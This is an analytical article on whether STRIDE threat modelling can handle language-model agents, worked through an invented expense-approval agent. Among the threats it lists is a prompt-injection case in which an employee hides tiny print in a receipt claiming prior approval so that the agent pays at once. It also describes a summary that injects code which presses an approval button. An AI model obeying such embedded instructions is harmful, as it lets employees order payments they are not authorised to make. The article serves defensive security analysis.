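# Can STRIDE-style threat modelling cover AI systems whose own outputs are the attack surface?

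## Threat modelling and language-model agents: the basic ideas

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, ideally before it is finished, and deciding what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is usually a diagram. The practice developed in software security, and its best-known tool is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

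STRIDE comes from Microsoft, where Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended in *The threats to our products* that every product team go through the STRIDE list at the design stage. According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, a retrospective by the threat-modelling consultancy Shostack + Associates, the 1999 article was the first to give the search for threats a structure, but it appeared in an internal company journal and was not publicly available for more than a decade.

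### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's secure-development programme, largely developed their wording between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the purpose of each.

Teams answer "What are we working on?" by describing the system, most often in a diagram, though a whiteboard sketch will do. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. STRIDE is a memory aid for answering "What can go wrong?" The question's plain wording also lets people who have never heard of STRIDE contribute, such as an executive who knows which losses would hurt but not which technical fault would cause them.

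To answer "What are we going to do about it?", the team can mitigate a risk with a control, eliminate it by redesign, transfer it to another party, or accept it and write down why. "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, found threats, and filed tickets, and grew into a question about whether the exercise was worth the effort. In the Manifesto, the question is whether the job was "good enough". Shostack, who helped write the Manifesto, thinks that version suits beginners but distracts from the long run, since nobody can easily say what good enough is.

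That last question is hard to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, admit that the field has no well-established measure of a threat model's quality. They also admit that a team can split a system into components and deal with the threats to each, but cannot prove that components which are safe separately stay safe together. Threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because the join breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Their example is a program that wasn't designed for the internet but is later connected to it. Connecting a text generator to a payment system is the same kind of join.

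In practice, teams repeat the procedure. The textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) summarises Microsoft's version as diagram, break, fix and verify, after which the team updates the diagram and starts again.

### Threat, vulnerability and attack

Kohnfelder and Garg define three terms, and the differences between them matter a lot for AI systems. A threat is "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise, that can have an undesirable effect" on a system's resources, such as a crash or a stranger reading a private file. A vulnerability is "some unfortunate characteristic that makes it possible for a threat to occur", such as weak file permissions or a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. An attack is "an action taken by a malicious intruder" who exploits vulnerabilities to make a threat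 occur.

So a threat, unlike an attack, need not have anyone behind it. The 1999 article includes threats with and without an intruder. Its examples include data corruption from a division by zero and a user who deletes sensitive files by mistake, which both meet the definition of a threat although neither involves an intruder.

Security engineers nonetheless have a reason to think mostly about attackers. Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of being triggered at random may not be worth addressing, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it. However, the Threat Modeling Manifesto lists exaggerated attention to adversaries among the things that spoil a threat model.

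The meaning of "threat" has also drifted. Shostack (2008) notes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people use the word both for the person attacking a system and for what might go wrong. The second sense is older and includes accidents, so it is the useful one for a system that can do harm without being attacked.

### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows a system as a set of places where data sits, moves or changes. It has four kinds of element:

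- **External entities**, drawn as rectangles, are people or other systems outside the team's control.
- **Processes**, drawn as circles, are running code.
- **Data stores**, drawn as two parallel lines, hold data at rest, in a file or a database for instance.
- **Data flows**, drawn as one-way arrows, carry information between the others.

In his 2008 paper, Shostack writes that Microsoft chose this notation because engineers find it easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through a system. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

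Threat modellers mark trust boundaries on the diagram with dotted lines. Shostack defines a trust boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels, meaning that code or people on one side may do things that those on the other may not. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*, a later training page, gives the example of users connecting to a secured company network over the internet. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and their working rule is that "you don't trust what's on the other side".

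They describe two views of data that never crosses a trust boundary. A strict theorist would ignore it because everything that touches it is trusted, while a strict practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They compromise by spending most of the effort on flows that cross a boundary, without treating the internal ones as free of risk.

The same article gives some rules for spotting errors in a diagram. Data should not come from nowhere or vanish, so each store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. A process must do the reading and writing, since data does not travel directly from a person's head to a disk (the authors call this mistake "psychokinesis"). Their first diagram of a sales-reporting system breaks the first rule because it shows results going into a database but nobody reading them. The customer had never mentioned the readers, who were the people whose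 access needed checking.

### Language models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. Its context window is all the text it can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares this window to "working memory" in *Context windows*. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* gives a maximum of a million tokens for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. In a working product, the user may have typed very little of the text in the window. The rest can be the developer's instructions, documents that the software has fetched, and the results of earlier steps.

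A model by itself produces only text. It affects the world through tool calls. The developer supplies a list of operations, such as sending an email or querying a database, and the format for requesting each one. When the model outputs a request naming a tool and its arguments, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, which complicates a diagram of the system because several searches may happen there before the customer's software receives anything.

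An agent runs this exchange in a loop. The software sends the large language model (LLM) a task, runs whatever tool the output asks for, returns the result and repeats until the model produces a final answer or something else stops the loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a software developer, had avoided the word for years and once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users. Some people still use it differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, means systems that do work "for you independently", and business people often mean a replacement for staff. Willison's narrower definition is better for threat modelling because an engineer can draw the loop in a diagram.

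### Why the same input can give different outputs

Engineers expect a step in ordinary software to be repeatable, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) expresses this as s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = fₖ(sₖ, xₖ), where sₖ is the state and xₖ the input at step k. Language models do not normally meet this expectation.

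One cause is deliberate random sampling. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should remove the randomness.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people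 are using the service. The researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of their two versions. An operator who accepts the slowdown can therefore remove variation at temperature 0, so it is not a fixed property of language models.

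Agents also vary in their actions, which might cause harm in a way that rephrasing a birthplace does not. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 questions that required searching for information. Ten runs on identical input produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Answers were right 82 to 87% of the time where an agent took no more than two distinct sequences, but only 41 to 65% of the time where it took four or more.

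Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested how consistently models make the tool calls of an office agent, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Yagubyan scored the similarity of each pair of runs from 0 to 1. The order of tools averaged 0.87, based on how many insertions, deletions or substitutions it would take to turn one sequence into the other. The arguments averaged 0.69, based on the share of matching entries. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

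Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, since many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. This is reassuring for a contact lookup, but it probably does not apply to payments, where the arguments are the payee and the amount.

Mandl and colleagues suggest ignoring variation in a model's output while the output is only a proposal, and checking the variation before the output changes an action or an official record. They treat two outputs y and y′ as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), where π keeps only the properties that later steps use. For an expense claim, π might keep the payee, the sum and the decision to pay, and drop the wording of the covering note. The test is sensible, but it depends on choosing the right properties in advance.

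### An expense-approval agent

A simple invented example is a company with an agent that handles employees' expense claims. When an employee sends in a receipt, the agent's software puts it into the model's context window, along with the company's spending rules and some standing instructions. If the claim is routine and within the rules, the model outputs a tool call that orders a payment. If the claim is large or doubtful, the agent asks a manager and waits for the answer. The payment service pays any order that comes from the agent and has the right form, without checking whether the claim is justified.

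The system diagram has a circle for the agent in the middle and a second circle, for the payment service, to its right. The employee is a rectangle on the far left, and the manager is a rectangle above the agent. Three pairs of parallel lines represent the data stores: the receipt inbox between the employee and the agent, the policy store below the agent, and the ledger beyond the payment service. Seven arrows connect these elements.

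| From | To | What the flow carries |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Receipt inbox | Receipts and a note explaining the claim |
| Receipt inbox | Agent | The text of the claim |
| Policy store | Agent | The company's spending rules |
| Agent | Manager | A summary and a request for approval |
| Manager | Agent | Approval or refusal |
| Agent | Payment service | A tool call with payee and sum |
| Payment service | Ledger | A record of the payment |

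That makes fourteen elements, near the small end of the range Shostack reported. Hernan and colleagues would object to some of the diagram's omissions. The employee writes to the inbox with no mail server in between. The diagram also leaves out the person in finance who would write the spending rules in a real company and the auditors who would read the ledger. The model and the software that runs its loop share a single circle, so the diagram doesn't show the text that passes between them.

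The modeller must decide where to draw the trust boundaries, shown as dotted lines. One belongs between the employee and the inbox, because the company does not control what employees send. Another separates the agent from the payment service, which has the authority to move money, and a third separates the agent from the manager, who can approve what the agent may not. The arrow from the inbox to the agent crosses none of these lines, but it carries the employee's words straight into the context window, so a cautious modeller might draw a fourth boundary there.

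### Target, tool user, insider

The 2025 textbook chapter lists a few subjects on which students could practise STRIDE, including a game console, a kitchen appliance and "a machine learning model like ChatGPT". Can STRIDE cover such a model when harm can enter through the model's own output? The expense agent makes the question more specific because its model can play three different roles.

The agent can be a target. For example, an employee might hide a sentence in a receipt telling it to approve the claim, which is called prompt injection. The agent is also a tool user, whose output moves money once the payment service acts on it. And it can be an insider, a party with authorised access whose actions harm the organisation, on purpose or not. Suppose the model misreads an honest receipt for $48.00 as $4,800 and orders the payment. The employee did nothing wrong, the agent had every permission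 it needed, and the ledger records the loss accurately. Under the 1999 definitions, a threat has come true even though no attack took place.

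## How STRIDE finds threats, and which threats its authors set aside

STRIDE sorts threats by the security property each one breaks. For example, a company wants to know who is submitting an expense claim, and the matching threat is that someone submits one under another person's name. Kohnfelder and Garg described the six kinds of threat in 1999 and, for most of their examples, named the missing defence that made the threat possible. Hernan and colleagues paired each threat with a property in 2006. Shostack published a similar chart in 2007, which Microsoft used to teach its engineers how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. Microsoft had previously asked them to brainstorm threats, but found that brainstorming "works a lot better with some structure".

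### The six categories

| Threat | What it means | Property it breaks | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Encrypted logins, and sequence numbers that expose a repeated message |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Access checks and digital signatures |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | Audit logs and signed messages |
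| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | Encryption and access checks |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unavailable | Availability | Limits on processing time and storage |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | Authorisation | Access checks, input checks and giving each program only the rights it needs |

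The defences in the last column are mostly the reverse of the flaws that Kohnfelder and Garg name in their examples.

Attackers can spoof machines and web pages as well as people. In one of the 1999 examples, a web page copies the system's login screen and collects the passwords typed into it. In another, an eavesdropper records a message that debits a bank account and sends the recording to the bank. The second message looks as genuine as the first, and the flaw is that the bank's software doesn't check whether it has already received the message.

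Tampering is unauthorised change to stored or moving data. Kohnfelder and Garg include indirect changes, where someone causes "a trusted entity to modify data improperly". For example, an employee might talk an honest bookkeeper into changing a record.

Repudiation, which Hernan and colleagues say "is about lying", is the least intuitive of the six because the harm is the lack of proof. If a user deletes a sensitive file and the system keeps no record of who deleted it, the user can deny it.

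Information disclosure differs from spoofing because the intruder gets the information directly, without posing as anyone. Kohnfelder and Garg give the example of a server that should act with its client's limited rights but uses its own wider rights instead, so the client can read anything the server can. The expense agent could have the same fault, because it handles one employee's claim at a time but can read every receipt in the inbox.

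According to the 1999 article, denial-of-service threats are among the hardest to stop, and it is often reasonable to leave them unaddressed, provided that the team identifies each case and gives a reason.

Elevation of privilege is the most serious category, because a successful attacker becomes part of the trusted system and can do anything that system can. The classic method is a buffer overflow, where the excess data contains the attacker's instructions and the computer runs them with the program's rights.

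STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism", since an attacker who has gained extra privileges may well use them to tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who removes a salesperson's computer from a list so that the salesperson can no longer report sales. They call this tampering, accept that others might call it denial of service, and advise readers not to worry about the label. The label's one practical use is in choosing defences, since each category has its own set and a threat in the wrong category may get a defence that does nothing for it.

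According to Shostack's 2008 paper, Microsoft's training also ranked the possible responses to a threat, from most to least preferred: redesign the system, use a standard defence such as an access-control list, invent a new defence (with caution), or accept the risk under the company's policies.

### STRIDE per element

A list of six threats does not tell a team where in the system to look. Under the method that Shostack calls "STRIDE per element", the team takes each element of the data-flow diagram in turn and considers only the threats that tend to affect that type of element. Hernan and colleagues published the chart:

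| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | | 2 |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 6 |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | | 3 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 3 |

Shostack adds that a data store used as a log raises the threat of repudiation, because people who want to deny an action have a reason to delete the record of it.

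The chart generalises from past flaws, which Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard studied using CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, and the cases of Microsoft's security response team. They never published the analysis. Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for the chart, which concentrates on the kinds of problem that lead Microsoft to issue updates, and he expected other organisations to change it. He notes that information disclosure by an external entity, which the chart leaves blank, would be a good description of some privacy problems. The chart dates from 2006 and draws on no experience of language models, so its blank cells are weak evidence that a model-based system is safe from those threats.

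Each filled cell is only a heading, such as "tampering with this flow", and a team still has to work out what could happen. Howard and Steve Lipner's book *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2006) provides threat trees to help with this. A tree begins with one kind of threat to one kind of element and branches into specific ways of carrying it out. In their sales-reporting example, Hernan and colleagues overlooked a simple attack when they went through the flows. They found it when they turned to the tree for tampering, whose first question is whether the flow has any protection against repeated messages. If it has none, a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could send in the same sales twice. Hernan and colleagues don't say whether something in the system already prevents this, and they make finding out the team's next task.

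An analyst who examines elements separately can miss threats that arise only when components interact. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, cites a study that applied STRIDE to a testbed for power-grid monitoring equipment. The researchers found STRIDE lightweight and effective for single components but likely to miss these threats.

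### Forty-six threats to the expense agent

The expense-approval agent has fourteen elements, and the chart turns them into 46 threats:

| Elements | Number | Threats each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities (employee, manager) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Processes (agent, payment service) | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Data stores (receipt inbox, policy store, ledger) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Data flows | 7 | 3 | 21 |
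| All | 14 | | 46 |

The total is 47 if the ledger counts as a log, and it probably should, since the company would rely on it to settle a dispute about a payment. Five of the threats, written out in full, look like this:

- Spoofing of the employee. Someone forges an employee's email address, sends in a receipt and names a new bank account for the payment. The inbox accepts the sender's address as proof of identity. The company can make employees log in before they submit a claim, and can pay only into the account it already uses for their salary.
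- Tampering with the flow from the employee to the inbox. An employee submits the same $300 hotel receipt twice, a week apart, and the company pays both times. This is the Hawaii attack in another setting. The software can compare the hotel, date and sum with those of earlier claims. Comparing image files would not be enough, because a second photograph of the same receipt is a different file.
- Repudiation by the manager. The manager approves a $3,000 claim that turns out to be for a family holiday, and insists that the agent's summary described a conference. If the company stored only the word "approved", it cannot tell whether the manager is lying or the agent wrote a false summary. It needs to keep the exact summary together with the manager's signed approval.
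- Information disclosure from the receipt inbox. Receipts can reveal which clients a salesperson is visiting, or which medicine an employee bought on a trip. A colleague who helps to run the mail system reads them out of curiosity. The company can encrypt the inbox, restrict who may open it and delete receipts when it no longer needs them.
- Elevation of privilege against the agent. An employee adds a line of tiny print to a receipt, stating that a manager has already approved the claim and that the agent should pay at once. Employees may submit claims but may not order payments. If the model follows the line, the employee has in effect ordered one. The payment service could limit the damage by refusing large sums unless it receives the manager's signed approval directly.

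The first four would also apply to an expense system with no language model, although the manager's excuse is more believable when a model wrote the summary. The chart also prompts a modeller to consider the fifth, which counts in STRIDE's favour. Anyone who asks how an outsider might gain the agent's rights has a fair chance of thinking of prompt injection.

The number 46 is only a rough count. Some cells, such as denial of service on the flow from the payment service to the ledger, contain little of interest, while others contain many separate attacks. The total also depends on how the modeller draws the system. Splitting the agent's circle into the model and the software that runs its loop would add one process and at least two flows, and therefore at least twelve threats, without changing the system.

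The model's misreading of the genuine $48.00 receipt as $4,800 is harder to classify. A modeller could call it tampering with the agent process, since Kohnfelder and Garg include data corrupted by faulty code under tampering. But the usual defences against tampering would not stop it, because nobody altered the receipt and the agent was authorised to do everything it did.

### Threats that "cannot be completely addressed in software"

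Kohnfelder and Garg did not think their six categories covered every threat. Their article ends with a list of threats that "cannot be completely addressed in software" and also need policies and procedures. Three of these threats come from people or programs that already have the access they need.

Privilege misuse happens when a user with administrative access breaks security procedures, for example by opening a document from an untrusted source. Kohnfelder and Garg describe it as very common, especially on personal computers where people never formally log in, so every user has full rights.

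A rogue administrator is a more extreme case. The authors write that administrators of Microsoft's products had "godlike powers", and that Microsoft could do very little to protect a system if its administrator turned against it. They add that administrators more often cause the problem unintentionally, by doing something ordinary, like browsing the web, while logged in with those powers.

Trust abuse occurs when software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, on purpose or not. The example is a program that sends a user's profile to its maker without asking. Here the software's supplier is the source of the threat, which is a striking point for two Microsoft employees to make in a Microsoft journal.

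Kohnfelder and Garg call these things attacks even when they are unintentional, although their own definition of an attack requires a malicious intruder.

The other items on the list are physical security, intellectual property violations, and Windows 95 and its successors, which didn't protect one user's data from other users.

The authors recommend three responses to administrators who misuse their powers. First, software can reduce the danger a little, and they point to two Windows 2000 features, Restricted Tokens and RunAs, which let a program run with different rights from the logged-in user's. Second, customers should set policies that keep people from doing everyday work in administrator accounts. Third, each product team should record in its security review whether the product addresses the problem and, if it does not, give a clear reason.

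So these threats were part of the review even though they fell outside the six categories. But the authors gave teams no procedure for finding them, and the chart that Microsoft later built has no row or column for them. Hernan and colleagues do remind readers that an attacker may be an insider with legitimate access to a database, but that insider is still an attacker, and an administrator who means no harm is easy to forget. The expense agent resembles that administrator in that it reads text from outside the company while holding the authority to order payments.

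### How many threats people find

Microsoft never published figures on how well STRIDE works, and most of the evidence comes from university courses. Researchers usually report precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team found.

The earliest of these studies was *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a publishing system for a newspaper company. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two experts then decided which threats in Howard and Lipner's trees applied to the system, and marked each report against that list. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39, nearly two thirds of the threats that applied.

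Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. In discussions at the final exams, the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access controls, and their precision and recall were both slightly lower.

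Tuma and Scandariato ran a larger experiment in 2016 and 2017, reprinted in Tuma's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021). They compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts consider pairs of connected elements, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. The 110 students worked in 27 teams on a system for monitoring homes remotely. About four fifths rated their own security expertise as limited or worse. The two methods had the same precision, but the teams that went element by element had better recall, and the difference was statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since looking at interactions should help analysts find threats that are hard to see when they consider each component separately. Tuma suggests that the more complicated documentation for STRIDE per interaction may partly explain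 the result.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, mostly in pairs. Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between the variants and did not measure recall. Precision was much lower than in the original experiment, partly because they counted a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or their assumptions. One team had 63 incorrect threats and 7 correct ones.

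| Study | Teams | Precision | Recall | Average time per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 25.1 person-hours |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 73.75 person-hours |
| Tuma, per element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 3.5 hours |
| Tuma, per interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.95 hours |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 | 0.40 | not measured | 2.27 hours |
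| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | not measured | 1.91 hours |

These figures are hard to compare across studies. Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of everyone in a team and included the time spent writing up each threat, while the later experiments timed the team as a whole. The studies also used different systems, versions of STRIDE and marking methods. I would trust little beyond the broad finding that beginners overlook roughly a third to two thirds of the threats on the experts' list.

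Two results are directly relevant to the expense agent. Diagrams in the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study had 14.3 elements on average, almost exactly as many as the agent's diagram. The experts calculated that an exhaustive analysis of such a diagram would produce 214 threats on average, because each cell of the chart can contain several. In Tuma and Scandariato's experiment, most teams were better at finding threats from outsiders than from insiders, and the insider threats they reported were very often unrealistic. Students in all three studies also found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of most other kinds.

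Professionals might do better, though there is less evidence about them. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that starts with identifying the most valuable assets. According to Tuma's preprint of the study, 15 people from two automotive organisations took part. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

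The student experiments have a more basic limit. The experts based their lists of existing threats on STRIDE itself, so a threat that fits none of its categories could not count as overlooked. Recall in these studies measures how well people apply STRIDE, but it doesn't show what STRIDE leaves out.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested STRIDE against a list of 48 threats they had compiled with a framework designed for AI agents. The threats were to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write the STRIDE analysis, on five versions of the system. It produced 124 threats, which fully or partly covered 32 of the 48. The tool missed four of the ten threats in which the meaning of a transaction goes wrong, for example when a validly signed payment differs from what the user wanted, but only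 one of the nine that concern authority. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with STRIDE being better at finding problems of permission than problems of meaning.

The tool may have caused some of the misses. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Aviv and colleagues also ran the tool only once on each version of the system, so a second run might have found different threats.

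### Five assumptions behind the method

STRIDE is now used with diagrams, charts, descriptions of attackers and systems for tracking flaws. The full method relies on five assumptions, some from the 1999 article and others added by later practice.

1. Each element has one role. The modeller decides whether something is an external entity, a process, a store or a flow, and that decision determines which threats to consider. This comes from later practice. Kohnfelder and Garg do not use data-flow diagrams, and discuss which threats apply to whole types of product, such as servers and desktop applications. The expense agent is a process on the diagram, but it also makes judgements that would otherwise be a bookkeeper's job.

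2. A system can tell instructions from data. The 1999 article implies this. Its authors list "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process" as a feature of elevation of privilege, and it only makes sense to call that a fault if a program can keep data and code apart. In the agent's context window, the company's rules and the employee's note are both just text.

3. Harm comes from an adversary whom the team can describe. The 1999 article is inconsistent here. Its definition of a threat includes accidents, but its description of spoofing features a "wily hacker". Later practice went further towards the adversary. Tuma and Scandariato's students had to state the capabilities an attacker would need for each threat, and some methods start from the attacker's resources and motives. Shostack warns that these are difficult to estimate for widely sold software, whose customers may face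 very different attackers.

4. Every harm violates one of the six properties. This is mainly a product of later practice, since Kohnfelder and Garg's closing list shows that they expected exceptions. Hernan and colleagues define security as the possession of all six properties, and integrity as data changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people". That could be stretched to include the misread receipt, but then "integrity" would mean little more than "correctness".

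5. Flaws are discrete, and a team can fix them. This is in the 1999 article, where the steps after finding threats are to identify vulnerabilities and "close security gaps". Later practice reinforced it: Shostack recommends treating threats as bugs and defences as features, because developers already know how to handle both. A buffer overflow fits this well, since a programmer can find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's tendency to misread one receipt in a thousand has no faulty line to rewrite.

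## What it means for a model's outputs to be the attack surface

A system's attack surface is, informally, the set of ways an attacker can get into it and do damage. Michael Howard, whose study of past flaws lay behind the STRIDE chart, introduced the idea at Microsoft. He counted the Windows features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and gave more weight to the more likely targets. An expert had to choose the features and weights. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced this method with a definition that includes outputs and depends only on how the system exchanges data with its surroundings.

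### The formal definition

Manadhata and Wing treat a system *s* as an automaton, a machine that moves between states by performing actions. Input actions receive data from outside, output actions send data out, and internal actions do neither. The system has an environment E = ⟨U, D, T⟩, where U is a user, D is a data store and T is the set of other systems. Its attack surface in that environment is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

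- M is the set of entry points and exit points. A direct entry point is an input action that receives data from the user, the data store or another system. A direct exit point is an output action that sends data to one of them. Internal actions that pass the data along count as indirect entry or exit points.
- C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which the user or another system communicates with *s*.
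- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are lasting data, such as files, that the user shares with the system and that the system reads at an entry point or writes at an exit point.

The expense agent has three direct entry points, where it reads a claim, reads the spending rules and receives the manager's answer. It has two direct exit points, the summary it sends to the manager and the tool call it sends to the payment service. The claims in the inbox are untrusted data items.

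Exit points belong in the definition because an attacker may learn something from what leaves the system, and because sending data out can itself do damage. Manadhata and Wing mention symlink attacks, in which an attacker plants a link where a program expects an ordinary file, so that the program overwrites a different file. Outputs were therefore part of the attack surface long before language models were connected to payment systems.

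The definition is very broad, because a "potential attack" is any sequence of actions that includes at least one of the system's inputs or outputs. This covers every correct payment as well as the misread $48.00 receipt. Manadhata and Wing prove that if system A's attack surface contains all of B's and more, and the two systems are otherwise alike, then every potential attack on B is also possible on A, and A has others besides (attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)). Removing an exit point therefore removes ordinary uses as well as potential attacks.

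Manadhata and Wing's model is less useful for harm without an attacker. It has a single user, who "represents the adversary", so it cannot represent a manager who honestly believes a false summary. It also rates an action's potential damage by the privilege the action runs with. An order for $48 and an order for $4,800 use the same action with the same privilege, so they get the same rating. Manadhata and Wing count only technical damage, such as gained privileges, although they say their framework could include lost money.

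### Why nobody can list the outputs

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. An email server can also send any text, so the number alone doesn't make language models unusual. But the server only passes on what somebody wrote, and a programmer can check that it does so without changing anything.

Manadhata and Wing describe each action by conditions that hold before and after it. One condition for the payment service might be that the company's balance falls by exactly the sum in the order, but an engineer can be sure of little more about the model than that it will produce some text. This makes flaws in the model hard to define. Manadhata and Wing define an error as a departure from the software's specification, and a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, but no one can specify the right summary of every receipt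 in advance. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem because, as they admit, programmers seldom write formal specifications.

Engineers can restrict the form of an output. For example, the agent's software could accept only tool calls that consist of a known employee and a positive number. It would still let through any payment that fits this form but has the wrong employee or the wrong number.

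Newer security frameworks don't cover this well either. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Threats arising from non-determinism had the worst coverage of nine categories, with a mean of 1.231 on a three-point scale where they expected at least 2. The exact score means little, because a language model drafted the threats and only one professional did the initial expert check. They argue, plausibly, that coverage is poor because most frameworks assume that software follows a predictable path and that someone can identify the hostile inputs.

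### Five routes from output to harm

A model's output has no effect until a person or system reads it or acts on it, which can happen in five ways. The STRIDE category often depends on whether an attacker caused the output.

| What happens to the output | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Software interprets it | Elevation of privilege fits well | Tampering fits fairly well |
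| Software carries it out as a tool call | Elevation of privilege fits well | Tampering fits badly |
| Another model reads it as an instruction | Elevation of privilege fits well | Elevation of privilege fits partly |
| A person believes it and acts | Tampering fits fairly well | Tampering fits badly |
| Its content harms someone outside the system | STRIDE covers the attack but not the harm | Nothing fits |

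STRIDE works best when software interprets the output. Suppose the company shows the agent's summaries to the manager as web pages, and one summary repeats a line of code from an employee's note. The manager's browser runs the code, which presses the approval button. This is a classic elevation of privilege, and the defence is to display summaries as plain text. That defence works equally well if the model produced the line by accident, so STRIDE still fits when there is no attacker. CWE, the public list of types of software flaw, already has an entry for programs that use AI output without validating it. But the modeller has to draw the browser as a process, because the STRIDE chart assigns only spoofing and repudiation to the manager.

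With tool calls, the STRIDE category depends more on why the model produced the output. If an employee's hidden text led the agent to order a payment, the category is elevation of privilege. Tampering is the closest category for the misread $48.00 receipt, but it would lead a team to use digital signatures, which wouldn't help because the agent would sign the wrong order too.

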